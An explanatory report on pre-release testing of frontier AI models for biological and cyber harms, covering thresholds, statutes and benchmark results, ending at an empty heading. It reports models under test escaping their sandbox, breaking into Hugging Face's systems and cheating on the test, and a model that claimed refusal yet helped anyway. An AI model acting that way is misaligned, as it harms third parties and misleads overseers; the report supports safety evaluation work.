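# Testing frontier AI models for severe harms before release, and what has counted as a reasonable safeguard

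## What developers are asked to test, and why before release

Pre-deployment testing for severe harms means examining an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its release to find out whether it could help cause mass casualties or very costly damage. Biological weapons and cyberattacks receive most of the attention. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run most of the tests, and outside researchers and government institutes run some.

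Researchers and governments ask AI developers to test their most capable models for severe harm, add safeguards in proportion to what the tests find, and hold a model back if the remaining risk is unreasonable. Companies have pledged to do roughly the same. Makers of drugs, cars and airliners also assess the risks of new products, but engineers design a car's brakes and then confirm that they work. A general-purpose AI model picks up its abilities during training, and developers often do not foresee which ones, as Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues pointed out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). For example, a company can unintentionally train a model that is good at breaking into computers.

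### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. An assistant used to draft a complaint letter may well run on one. Shevlane and colleagues added a second condition, that the model differ from existing ones in scale, design or mix of abilities, because researchers understand a novel model less well. Legislators have preferred numerical thresholds, which bills in California and New York set at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training (a one followed by 26 zeros) at a cost above $100 million.

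Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Suppose 40 out of 100 people complete a difficult tax return correctly using a search engine, and 70 out of another 100 do so using a search engine and an AI model. The uplift is 30 percentage points, with the search-engine group as the baseline. The same model can give some people much more uplift than others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide by Carter Musheno published by the Washington research institute CSIS, compares the resources needed for an attack to a ladder. A state programme or a trained expert already has many of the rungs and a novice has few, so a tester has to ask which missing rungs the model supplies, and to whom.

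A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance that someone will cause harm with a model's dangerous abilities. Pharmacists do something similar when they keep certain medicines behind the counter and require a prescription. AI developers filter questions and answers, watch accounts for abuse, reserve some functions for vetted customers, and train models to refuse some requests.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests and safeguards. Its readers may be regulators or journalists as often as users.

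Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. A developer can withdraw a model that people use only through its own service, but it can't withdraw copies they have already downloaded. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers don't release the training data and code.

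### Why the test comes before release

Releasing a model sharply increases its exposure to the outside world, and with that the possible risk. How much the developer can do afterward depends on the form of release.

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can look for abuse, close accounts, tighten a filter for every user at once, or switch the model off. These measures can't take back help the model has already given, such as a piece of attack code, but they can limit how long a mistake goes uncorrected.

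The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review published by Britain's technology department, explains why a developer cannot reliably undo the release of a model's weights. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down their copies, which makes misuse harder for casual wrongdoers, but motivated people can find the file elsewhere or may have already saved it. A corrected version helps only if users choose to install it, and users who want to remove the safeguards can do so far more easily than on a hosted model. The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model, so it may never learn that something went wrong.

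Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases one-directional because a company cannot close a model again after opening it. They conclude that developers should set a lower threshold of ability for concern with open-weight models, because few controls remain after release to limit the harm from a mistake. This conclusion carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes model weights, wrote the framework jointly with Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety.

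Openness also has large benefits, which the same framework discusses over several pages. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model to their needs. Running and retraining the largest open-weight models also takes considerable computing power and skill, so the danger comes mostly from well-resourced actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the added risk. To know whether its model belongs in that group, a developer needs test results before it publishes the weights.

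Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and still produce a large total. This is a problem for the approach, which some people favor, of judging each release only by the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

Testing before release also takes time that commercial schedules may not allow. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum testing period, including time for outsiders to test, and advised developers not to make firm promises to customers or investors about launch dates. A company that has already announced a launch date will find it hard to act on a bad test result.

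### Why release is an imperfect line

A developer's staff use a model before its customers do. Shevlane and colleagues noted in 2023 that a developer might need to test a model before its own engineers rely on it for programming, because a capable model could insert subtle weaknesses into the company's code.

In July 2026 harm occurred even earlier, during testing. OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. By OpenAI's preliminary account, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. Musheno also cites a timeline according to which OpenAI had seen related behaviour during training weeks earlier, patched the immediate weaknesses and resumed. Shevlane and colleagues had listed harm during testing among the hazards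 of their own proposal, so the possibility was known, but the containment was still inadequate.

Legislators have tried to make developers' duties begin before public release. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, both imposed duties on a developer's own use of a model. Both exempted use for training and evaluation, which is where the Hugging Face break-in began. SB 1047 would have partly closed that gap by also requiring cybersecurity protections and a means of shutdown before training started.

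A model can also get out through theft, without its developer deciding to release it. Stolen weights pose much the same risks as published ones, potentially without any of the mitigations. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

Developers cannot treat testing as finished once a model is released. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could significantly raise its performance. Developers also add tools and further training after launch. A pre-release test gives the best estimate available at the time, and Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to keep revising that estimate for as long as the model stayed in use.

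### How the request took shape

In early 2023, developers commonly tested models for bias, truthfulness and offensive language, but there were very few tests for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, before the wider release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the models could spread and sustain themselves without human help.

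Shevlane and colleagues published their paper that May, with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. They proposed that developers test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it tends to use them harmfully. Their list of capabilities included cyberattack, weapons acquisition, deception and political strategy. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it did not behave as intended. Test results would feed into a risk assessment, which would inform, or even bind, the decision to release. They called testing necessary but not sufficient, and warned that too much faith in it could lead companies to release risky models under a false sense of security.

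Two months later, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the voluntary commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to misuse a model or make it fail, on subjects including biological, chemical and cyber risks. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights and to publish reports on significant new models. Eight more firms, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, according to Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).

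The commitments had gaps. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only models more powerful overall than any then released. They did not require a company to withhold a model, however dangerous it was. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, noted that the text did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

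The missing stopping rule came in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai (now Z.AI) and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, asks each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to assess its models against them before deployment. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

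This pledge went much further than the White House text, though each company still chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and could revise its approach if it explained why. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international safety report, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) and said regulation would have to accompany it.

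The phrase "reasonable safeguards" comes from attempts to regulate AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used it in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed the vetoed SB 1047. The committee wrote that SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models and "implement reasonable safeguards" before release.

That was a paraphrase. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling it. New York's bill, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), called for "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and contained a similar ban. (The signed law, as its sponsor's announcement describes it,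 centres on detailed safety plans that developers must review every year.)

The committee's shorthand combines "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk", but the difference affects what a judge would examine. "Reasonable care" concerns the developer's conduct: what it knew, what it tried and how thoroughly. "Unreasonable risk" concerns the danger that remains, so even a careful developer could fail to meet that standard.

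### The steps in order

Shevlane and colleagues, the Seoul commitments, and the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI divide the work differently but follow much the same sequence.

| Step | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Describe who might cause it, by what steps, and how much model ability would be too much | The developer, with advice from governments and subject experts; legislators where a statute defines the harm |
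| Test | Measure what the model can do, and how much it helps people | The developer's own testers, outside researchers, government institutes |
| Interpret | Judge what the results mean for a real attacker, compared with the baseline | The developer's risk staff and specialists in biology or computer security |
| Decide | Release, restrict, delay or withhold | The developer's leadership |
| Safeguard | Put protections in place and test whether they hold | The developer's engineering and security teams |
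| Have it checked | Review the tests, the safeguards and the reasoning | Independent auditors, outside researchers, government institutes |
| Report | Publish a system card and disclose serious incidents | The developer, to the public and to authorities |

In practice, a developer often repeats part of this sequence. If a test reveals a dangerous ability, the company adds safeguards and then has to decide again whether to deploy the model, because the Seoul text permits deployment only when the remaining risk stays below the threshold. If the company releases the weights openly, it can't reverse that second decision, because others can keep their copies.

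The developer carries out or controls most of the steps and also earns the revenue from a release. Shevlane and colleagues still considered internal testing essential, because a company's own researchers know the model's design and usually have deeper access to it than outsiders. They suggested a testing group that is independent of the teams building the models and reports directly to the organisation's leaders, with external auditors to judge separately whether the model is safe to release.

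## Deciding which harms count and what level of capability calls for safeguards

Before testing a model for severe harm, developers have to decide which harms count and how much help from the model would be too much. They write threat models, which describe possible attacks, and set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they say they need stronger safeguards. California and New York have also defined severe harm by statute, but their definitions differ from the companies', so the same model can exceed the limit under one definition but not another.

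### Building a threat model

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, what steps they would take, and where an AI model could help. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains how developers build threat models for cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, based the report on discussions among its members.

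Staff usually begin with the worst outcomes they can foresee. They may study past attacks, such as the Morris worm of 1988 or NotPetya in 2017, or ask security specialists. They then write a scenario that identifies the attacker, the skills, tools and money the attacker is assumed to have, the stages of the attack, and the estimated damage.

In an invented case, a small criminal group tries to attack a large port. Its members have about as much training in computer security as an undergraduate. They would have to find a flaw in the port's software, spread through its network, and disable the systems that schedule cargo. The developer's staff estimate that a successful attack would cost $700 million and cause no deaths or serious injuries.

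The developer next needs to find the bottleneck, the step most likely to stop the attackers. Suppose the group has a 2% chance of finding a usable flaw and a 50% chance at each of the two later steps. Its overall chance of success is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5%. A model that made the last step certain would only double that, to 1%. A model that raised the chance of finding a flaw to 40% would raise the overall chance to 10%, a twentyfold increase. The developer should therefore concentrate its tests and safeguards on the model's ability to help find flaws.

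Real estimates are much rougher than this, and attackers change their methods, so the Forum wants developers to keep revising their threat models. It also suggests that developers consider linking each threat model to particular tests. A reviewer can ask for that link, because without it a developer may report good results on tests that have little to do with the attack it fears.

### How the statutes define severe harm

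Legislators have mostly defined severe harm by the number of casualties, the cost of the damage and the model's part in causing it. SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act called this "critical harm". California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of such harm. New York has since adopted that term (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

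| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | The model's part in the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, but not for weapons | Causing or materially enabling the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a serious crime committed with little human oversight, or a comparable harm |
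| RAISE Act as passed (New York, 2025) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Causing or materially enabling harm through such a weapon, or through a crime committed with no meaningful human intervention |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with such a weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or escape from its developer's or user's control |
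| RAISE Act as amended (New York, 2026) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | As in SB 53 |

In the California Legislature's text of SB 1047, the $500 million damage threshold applied to cyberattacks and to models acting with little supervision. An attack with a biological weapon had to cause mass casualties to count, regardless of the financial damage.

SB 53's casualty threshold fell during drafting. An earlier version required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The final threshold is lower than the one New York first passed, because fewer casualties are enough to meet it, although Gluck calls it higher in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

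New York's current wording comes from an amendment that the governor signed in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Comparisons written in 2025 therefore give the wrong definition for New York.

SB 1047 and SB 53 treat cyberattacks very differently. SB 1047 covered a model that gave a person precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs the model at every stage would seem to fall outside that clause, however much the model helps. SB 53 also requires the harm to arise from a single incident, whereas SB 1047 allowed for a series of cyberattacks. A thousand attacks costing $2 million each would add up to $2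 billion, but none would come close to SB 53's threshold.

### The exclusion for public information

SB 1047 excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. SB 53 excludes risk from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". The 2026 amendment to New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same exclusion.

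This exclusion stops a law from treating a model as dangerous for repeating information found in a library book. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model collects scattered facts, fits them to one person's situation and corrects that person's mistakes. Each fact may be public, but a developer would struggle to show that the finished advice already exists in a similar form. In the port case, the exclusion would not cover a flaw that nobody had published.

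The original New York bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had no such exclusion. Instead, harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The current exclusion depends on where else the information is available rather than on what the developer could have done.

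### The companies' thresholds

Companies could use triggers other than capability. The Forum notes that computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and that the probability of harm is what people care about but very hard to estimate. For cyber risks, most of its members use capability as a compromise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons with serious potential for catastrophe, and to use them. The second concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who may number only in the hundreds.

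For biology, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also separated novices from experts, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework referred to attackers with low to medium resources. The Frontier Model Forum listed its members' cyber thresholds in February 2026.

| Developer | Biology | Cyber (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026: significant help for people with basic technical training; separately, replacing scarce specialists in the development of new weapons | Significantly improving or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
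| OpenAI, High | April 2025: meaningful help that lets novices create known threats | Removing bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | April 2025: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without human intervention | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from a general goal |
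| Google DeepMind | September 2025: enough uplift to attackers with low to medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic's entry for cyber predates its current policy, whose table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. The company may still have a cyber threshold, because it writes in the policy that it handles statutory definitions, such as SB 53's, in separate compliance frameworks.

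These policies also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and in May it rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, from July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. A reviewer should judge a release by the version in force on the day of the decision and check what had changed shortly before.

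### Novices and experts

Novice uplift increases the number of people who could carry out a known kind of attack, because the model supplies explanations, planning or troubleshooting that a trained person would not need. "Novice" is slightly misleading, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have in mind people with some technical education.

Expert uplift affects far fewer people, but they can do more with it. A team with money, equipment and trained staff may lack one rare skill, and a model that supplies it could make possible an attack that nobody could carry out before. A developer can't infer one kind of uplift from the other, because a model can teach beginners basic methods well and still be of no use to a specialist, or give answers that help a specialist greatly but that a beginner can't understand.

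Most cyber thresholds concern attackers with little skill. The Forum acknowledges that its members' frameworks generally leave out highly skilled and well-resourced groups, although these may do the greatest harm. Such groups may gain less from today's models, but this should be tested. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception because it covers both low-skilled attackers and well-resourced experts.

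The thresholds also depend on words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material". The Forum concedes that developers must interpret these words themselves, and that this makes companies hard to compare. Some researchers have proposed numerical thresholds for uplift. Unless a company fixes a number or a worked example in advance, it can decide what "significant" means after seeing the results.

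A company may recommend more at a capability threshold than it commits to doing. At its chemical and biological thresholds, Anthropic commits to maintaining at least its existing protections, known as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do. It also recommends that developers give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company does not unconditionally commit to doing so.

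### One model, several answers

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can find unknown flaws in port software and write working code to exploit them. Suppose also that a criminal group could not do this without the model. The group would still have to choose the target and direct every later stage of the attack.

The model meets OpenAI's High threshold because it automates finding and exploiting valuable software flaws. It also meets Amazon's threshold, which applies if a moderately skilled person could use the model to find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation. It falls below OpenAI's Critical threshold because it works on only one kind of software and needs people to plan the attack. It also falls below Meta's first cyber threshold, which requires a fully automated attack.

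The estimated $700 million of damage would have met SB 1047's threshold, assuming the port counts as critical infrastructure. It falls short of SB 53's threshold, and SB 53's cyber clause probably wouldn't cover the attack anyway because the group controlled it. The developer could correctly report that its model poses no "catastrophic risk" of this kind under California law, while another company's framework would call for stronger safeguards. Saying that a model is "below the threshold" therefore means little unless the developer says which threshold.

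### Should only added risk count?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that assessors should look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology such as web search. They were writing about openly released models, and they also wanted assessors to consider how well existing defences would cope. Assessors commonly overlook marginal risk, but a test showing that a model can answer dangerous questions is weak evidence of added risk if a search engine answers them equally well.

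Small additions can still build up over a series of releases, as Bengio and colleagues warned, because each new model becomes part of the existing technology. Suppose the criminal group has a 0.5% chance of success without AI, and a rule permits any release that adds no more than two percentage points to that chance. Four companies release models in turn, each adding two points. Every release complies with the rule, but the group's chance is now 8.5%, or 17 times the original.

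Comparing a model with current tools is still useful. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another won't stop them, and it may deprive the port's own engineers of a way to find the flaw first. But a rival's hosted model with working safeguards doesn't give attackers the same help, so it is a weak reason to release a model without safeguards.

A fixed baseline doesn't shift as newer models become available. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, and OpenAI's 2025 biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021. Under SB 53, information is public only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model, so an earlier chatbot's answers don't count. Amazon's cyber threshold, by contrast, measures uplift beyond "other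 publicly available research or tools", which could come to include other companies' models.

A fixed baseline is better for deciding whether a model is dangerous, while a comparison with current tools helps to decide what withholding it would achieve. A developer should publish both. Anthropic now does something close to this. Its earlier policy committed it to bringing its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever others did. The 2026 policy dropped that commitment, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, it could let the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic instead promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk. If a marginal-risk argument is a major part of a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

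## Testing what a model knows about biology

The companies' biology thresholds depend on how much a model helps people. Trials with human participants measure this most directly, but developers also use two cheaper kinds of test. In a question set, a model answers difficult questions and testers compare its score with human experts' scores. In an agent task, a model does a job on a computer with tools such as web search, a programming language or specialist biology software.

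### What the tests measure and leave out

Many of the question sets deal with practical problems, such as why an experiment failed. Some of the knowledge they test is tacit, meaning that scientists learn it by doing the work and rarely write it down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company tests this knowledge because it suspects that learning laboratory skills is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice trying to create a known biological threat.

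Agent tasks show whether a model can apply its knowledge over several steps. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported in *SecureBio AI* that agents in their 2025 tests used AI tools for designing proteins effectively, but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a longer design process. Mueller and Donoughe work at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks and whose tests most of the leading developers use.

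Someone who gets correct advice from a model may still lack the hands-on skill, equipment or dangerous materials to carry it out, and neither kind of test measures this. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* notes that high barriers to entry have kept the number of people with dangerous virology knowledge small. A model's test score does not measure how many of those barriers remain.

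Laboratory work is also messier than most test questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) points out that scientists deal with failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from published figures may miss. It introduces 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, though the model still interprets the data without producing it.

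### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. They developed its 322 questions with 57 expert virologists. The questions cover practical laboratory methods that could serve both medicine and weapons, so the test measures skills close to those an attacker would need. The designers left out overtly hazardous material.

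Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model or person must select every true statement and no false ones to score. Someone guessing at random has about a one in 16 chance of scoring with four statements and about a one in 1,000 chance with ten.

The 36 virologists who took the test scored 22.1% on average. The strict scoring helps explain the low average, since they got credit for a question only if they judged every statement in it correctly. A virologist who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time has about a 21% chance (0.8⁷) of getting all seven statements in a question right.

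Several AI models outscored most of the experts from the start. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each model ten times on eight biology tests. The best score on the VCT questions without images more than quadrupled over that period, and OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists.

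AI Frontiers responded by warning that public AI systems risked "turning amateurs into capable threat actors". This went further than the evidence, because the test compared models with experts on written questions and did not have amateurs attempt any tasks with a model's help.

Models have continued to improve. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on that model's system card. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) gives a score of about 61% for OpenAI's newest model, level with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top of SecureBio's chart. The model did equally well on a revised version of the test that is harder to pass with shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its score.

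A score of 61% is nearly three times the experts' average, but the difference in knowledge may be smaller than that ratio suggests. Assuming for simplicity that every question has seven statements, a model must judge about 93% of statements correctly to score 61%, while the experts' average corresponds to judging about 80% correctly.

The VCT also remained useful for longer than comparable tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology. Those tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

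### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

From 2 to 9 April 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints (saved versions) of the model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block biological content, but the model could still refuse requests because OpenAI had trained it to.

SecureBio ran four question sets on the later checkpoint.

| Question set | Subject | GPT-5.5's score | Questions refused |
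|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | Rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on the first three sets. On World Class Bio it outscored all but one expert, who had answered only two questions. Experts often answered only part of a set, so some individual comparisons rest on few answers. Even so, only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had beaten every expert on the VCT.

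Refusals make it hard to rank models. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20. Its score is 60% if testers treat refusals as wrong answers, 75% if they leave them out, and 80% if they treat them as correct. SecureBio leaves them out. Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, beat GPT-5.5 on the human pathogen test by that method, but it refused more than 90% of the questions, so its score is very weak evidence of how it would have done on the questions it refused.

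The agent tasks were less conclusive. SecureBio's first set has three tasks, which include designing DNA sequences and writing code for a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on all three and did better than the median expert, but it set no record scores. It reasoned well about biology but sometimes made basic programming mistakes, such as indenting a script incorrectly.

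A second set covers nine tasks in a protein-design project. The model refused so often that SecureBio had few results to analyse, and many of the refusals were incomplete. On one task the model stated a refusal in every run, yet it often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. A tester who recorded only whether the model had refused would have missed this help.

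Three SecureBio scientists with doctorates also spent about 22 hours talking to the two checkpoints. The model usually discussed risky subjects in general terms and withheld practical details. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much the model helped novices, but that experienced people might still use it to choose a line of research or spot an obstacle. A harmless-sounding explanation sometimes weakened the model's refusals. The model also misread a published paper and confidently defended its reading until one of the scientists pointed out the mistake.

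SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. It had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the model's refusals. Because it tested the model with the filters off, it also could not judge how often the finished product would refuse.

### Results from late 2026

OpenAI used four question sets to judge whether GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had reached the company's High threshold for biology, which covers help to novices. For three of the sets, the baseline is roughly the score an expert would need to beat 80% of other experts. For the fourth, on tacit knowledge, it is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

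| Question set | Comparison figure | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model, and by that measure Astra passed three of the four tests. The tacit-knowledge result depends entirely on counting refusals this way. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to more frequent refusals rather than greater ability. As a precaution, it decided to treat Astra as High, and said that laboratory trials with people might eventually change that conclusion.

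For the Critical threshold, which concerns new threats, OpenAI had Astra predict the results of real biological experiments in four tasks, three of them with unpublished data. Astra scored below the threshold OpenAI had set for each task. On a task about proteins, where a perfect prediction would score 1, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.30. On a task about the engineered viruses that scientists use to carry genes, Astra scored 0.528, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and below the threshold of 0.600.

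SecureBio also tested Astra and found more progress on agent tasks than on questions. In one task, models rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. A version of Astra without trained refusals reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On World Class Bio, Astra scored 61.6%, below its predecessor's 67.6%.

The results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, were similarly mixed. SecureBio found modest gains on two question sets, lower scores on two others, and no clear increase in biological ability. Its most important finding was that, with the biological filters off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests in a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Previous versions had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions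 with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault would have mattered mainly where the filters were off or someone had got past them.

OpenAI again rated the model High for biology, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes two newer kinds of test from the company's report. In the first, the model worked without human guidance on a simulated laboratory project that involved harmless organisms and would have taken weeks in reality. This is closer to practical work than answering a set of questions, but the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

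In the second, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They judged that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. OpenAI had told them to use short, open-ended prompts, as someone without specialist knowledge might, so their verdict is weaker evidence about what a specialist could get from the model with sustained effort.

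### What a low or high score supports

A low score can suggest that a model is not dangerous yet if the test is easier than the real task. OpenAI reasons this way about its protein task, in which the model is given about half of the measurements and predicts the rest. This is a much narrower problem than designing something new, so a model that does badly at it probably can't do the harder work either.

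This reasoning has limits because a low score may reflect refusals or too little elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound for that reason. A developer also has to choose what score counts as low. OpenAI says setting a threshold is difficult for three of its four Critical tasks, and it based its preliminary figures partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

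A high score shows that the model has knowledge an attacker could use, but not that anyone could complete a weapon with it. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of working out a suitable method, a 10% chance of carrying it out and a 10% chance of obtaining the materials. The overall chance is 0.05%. A model that made the first step certain would raise this to 1%. The novice would still probably fail, but the risk would be 20 times higher, and higher still if the model's advice also made up for some of the missing practical skill. A question set can't measure how far the advice would do that, and Mueller and Donoughe call the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question.

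Question sets can no longer rule out that the leading models could seriously help novices. Anthropic already assumes that several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, can give such help with known weapons. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the company's tests therefore focus on whether the model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. On one such test, of predicting the function of biological sequences, the earlier Mythos Preview did better on average than three-quarters of a group of leading American specialists but did not consistently match the top tenth.

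## Measuring whether a model helps people do laboratory or planning work

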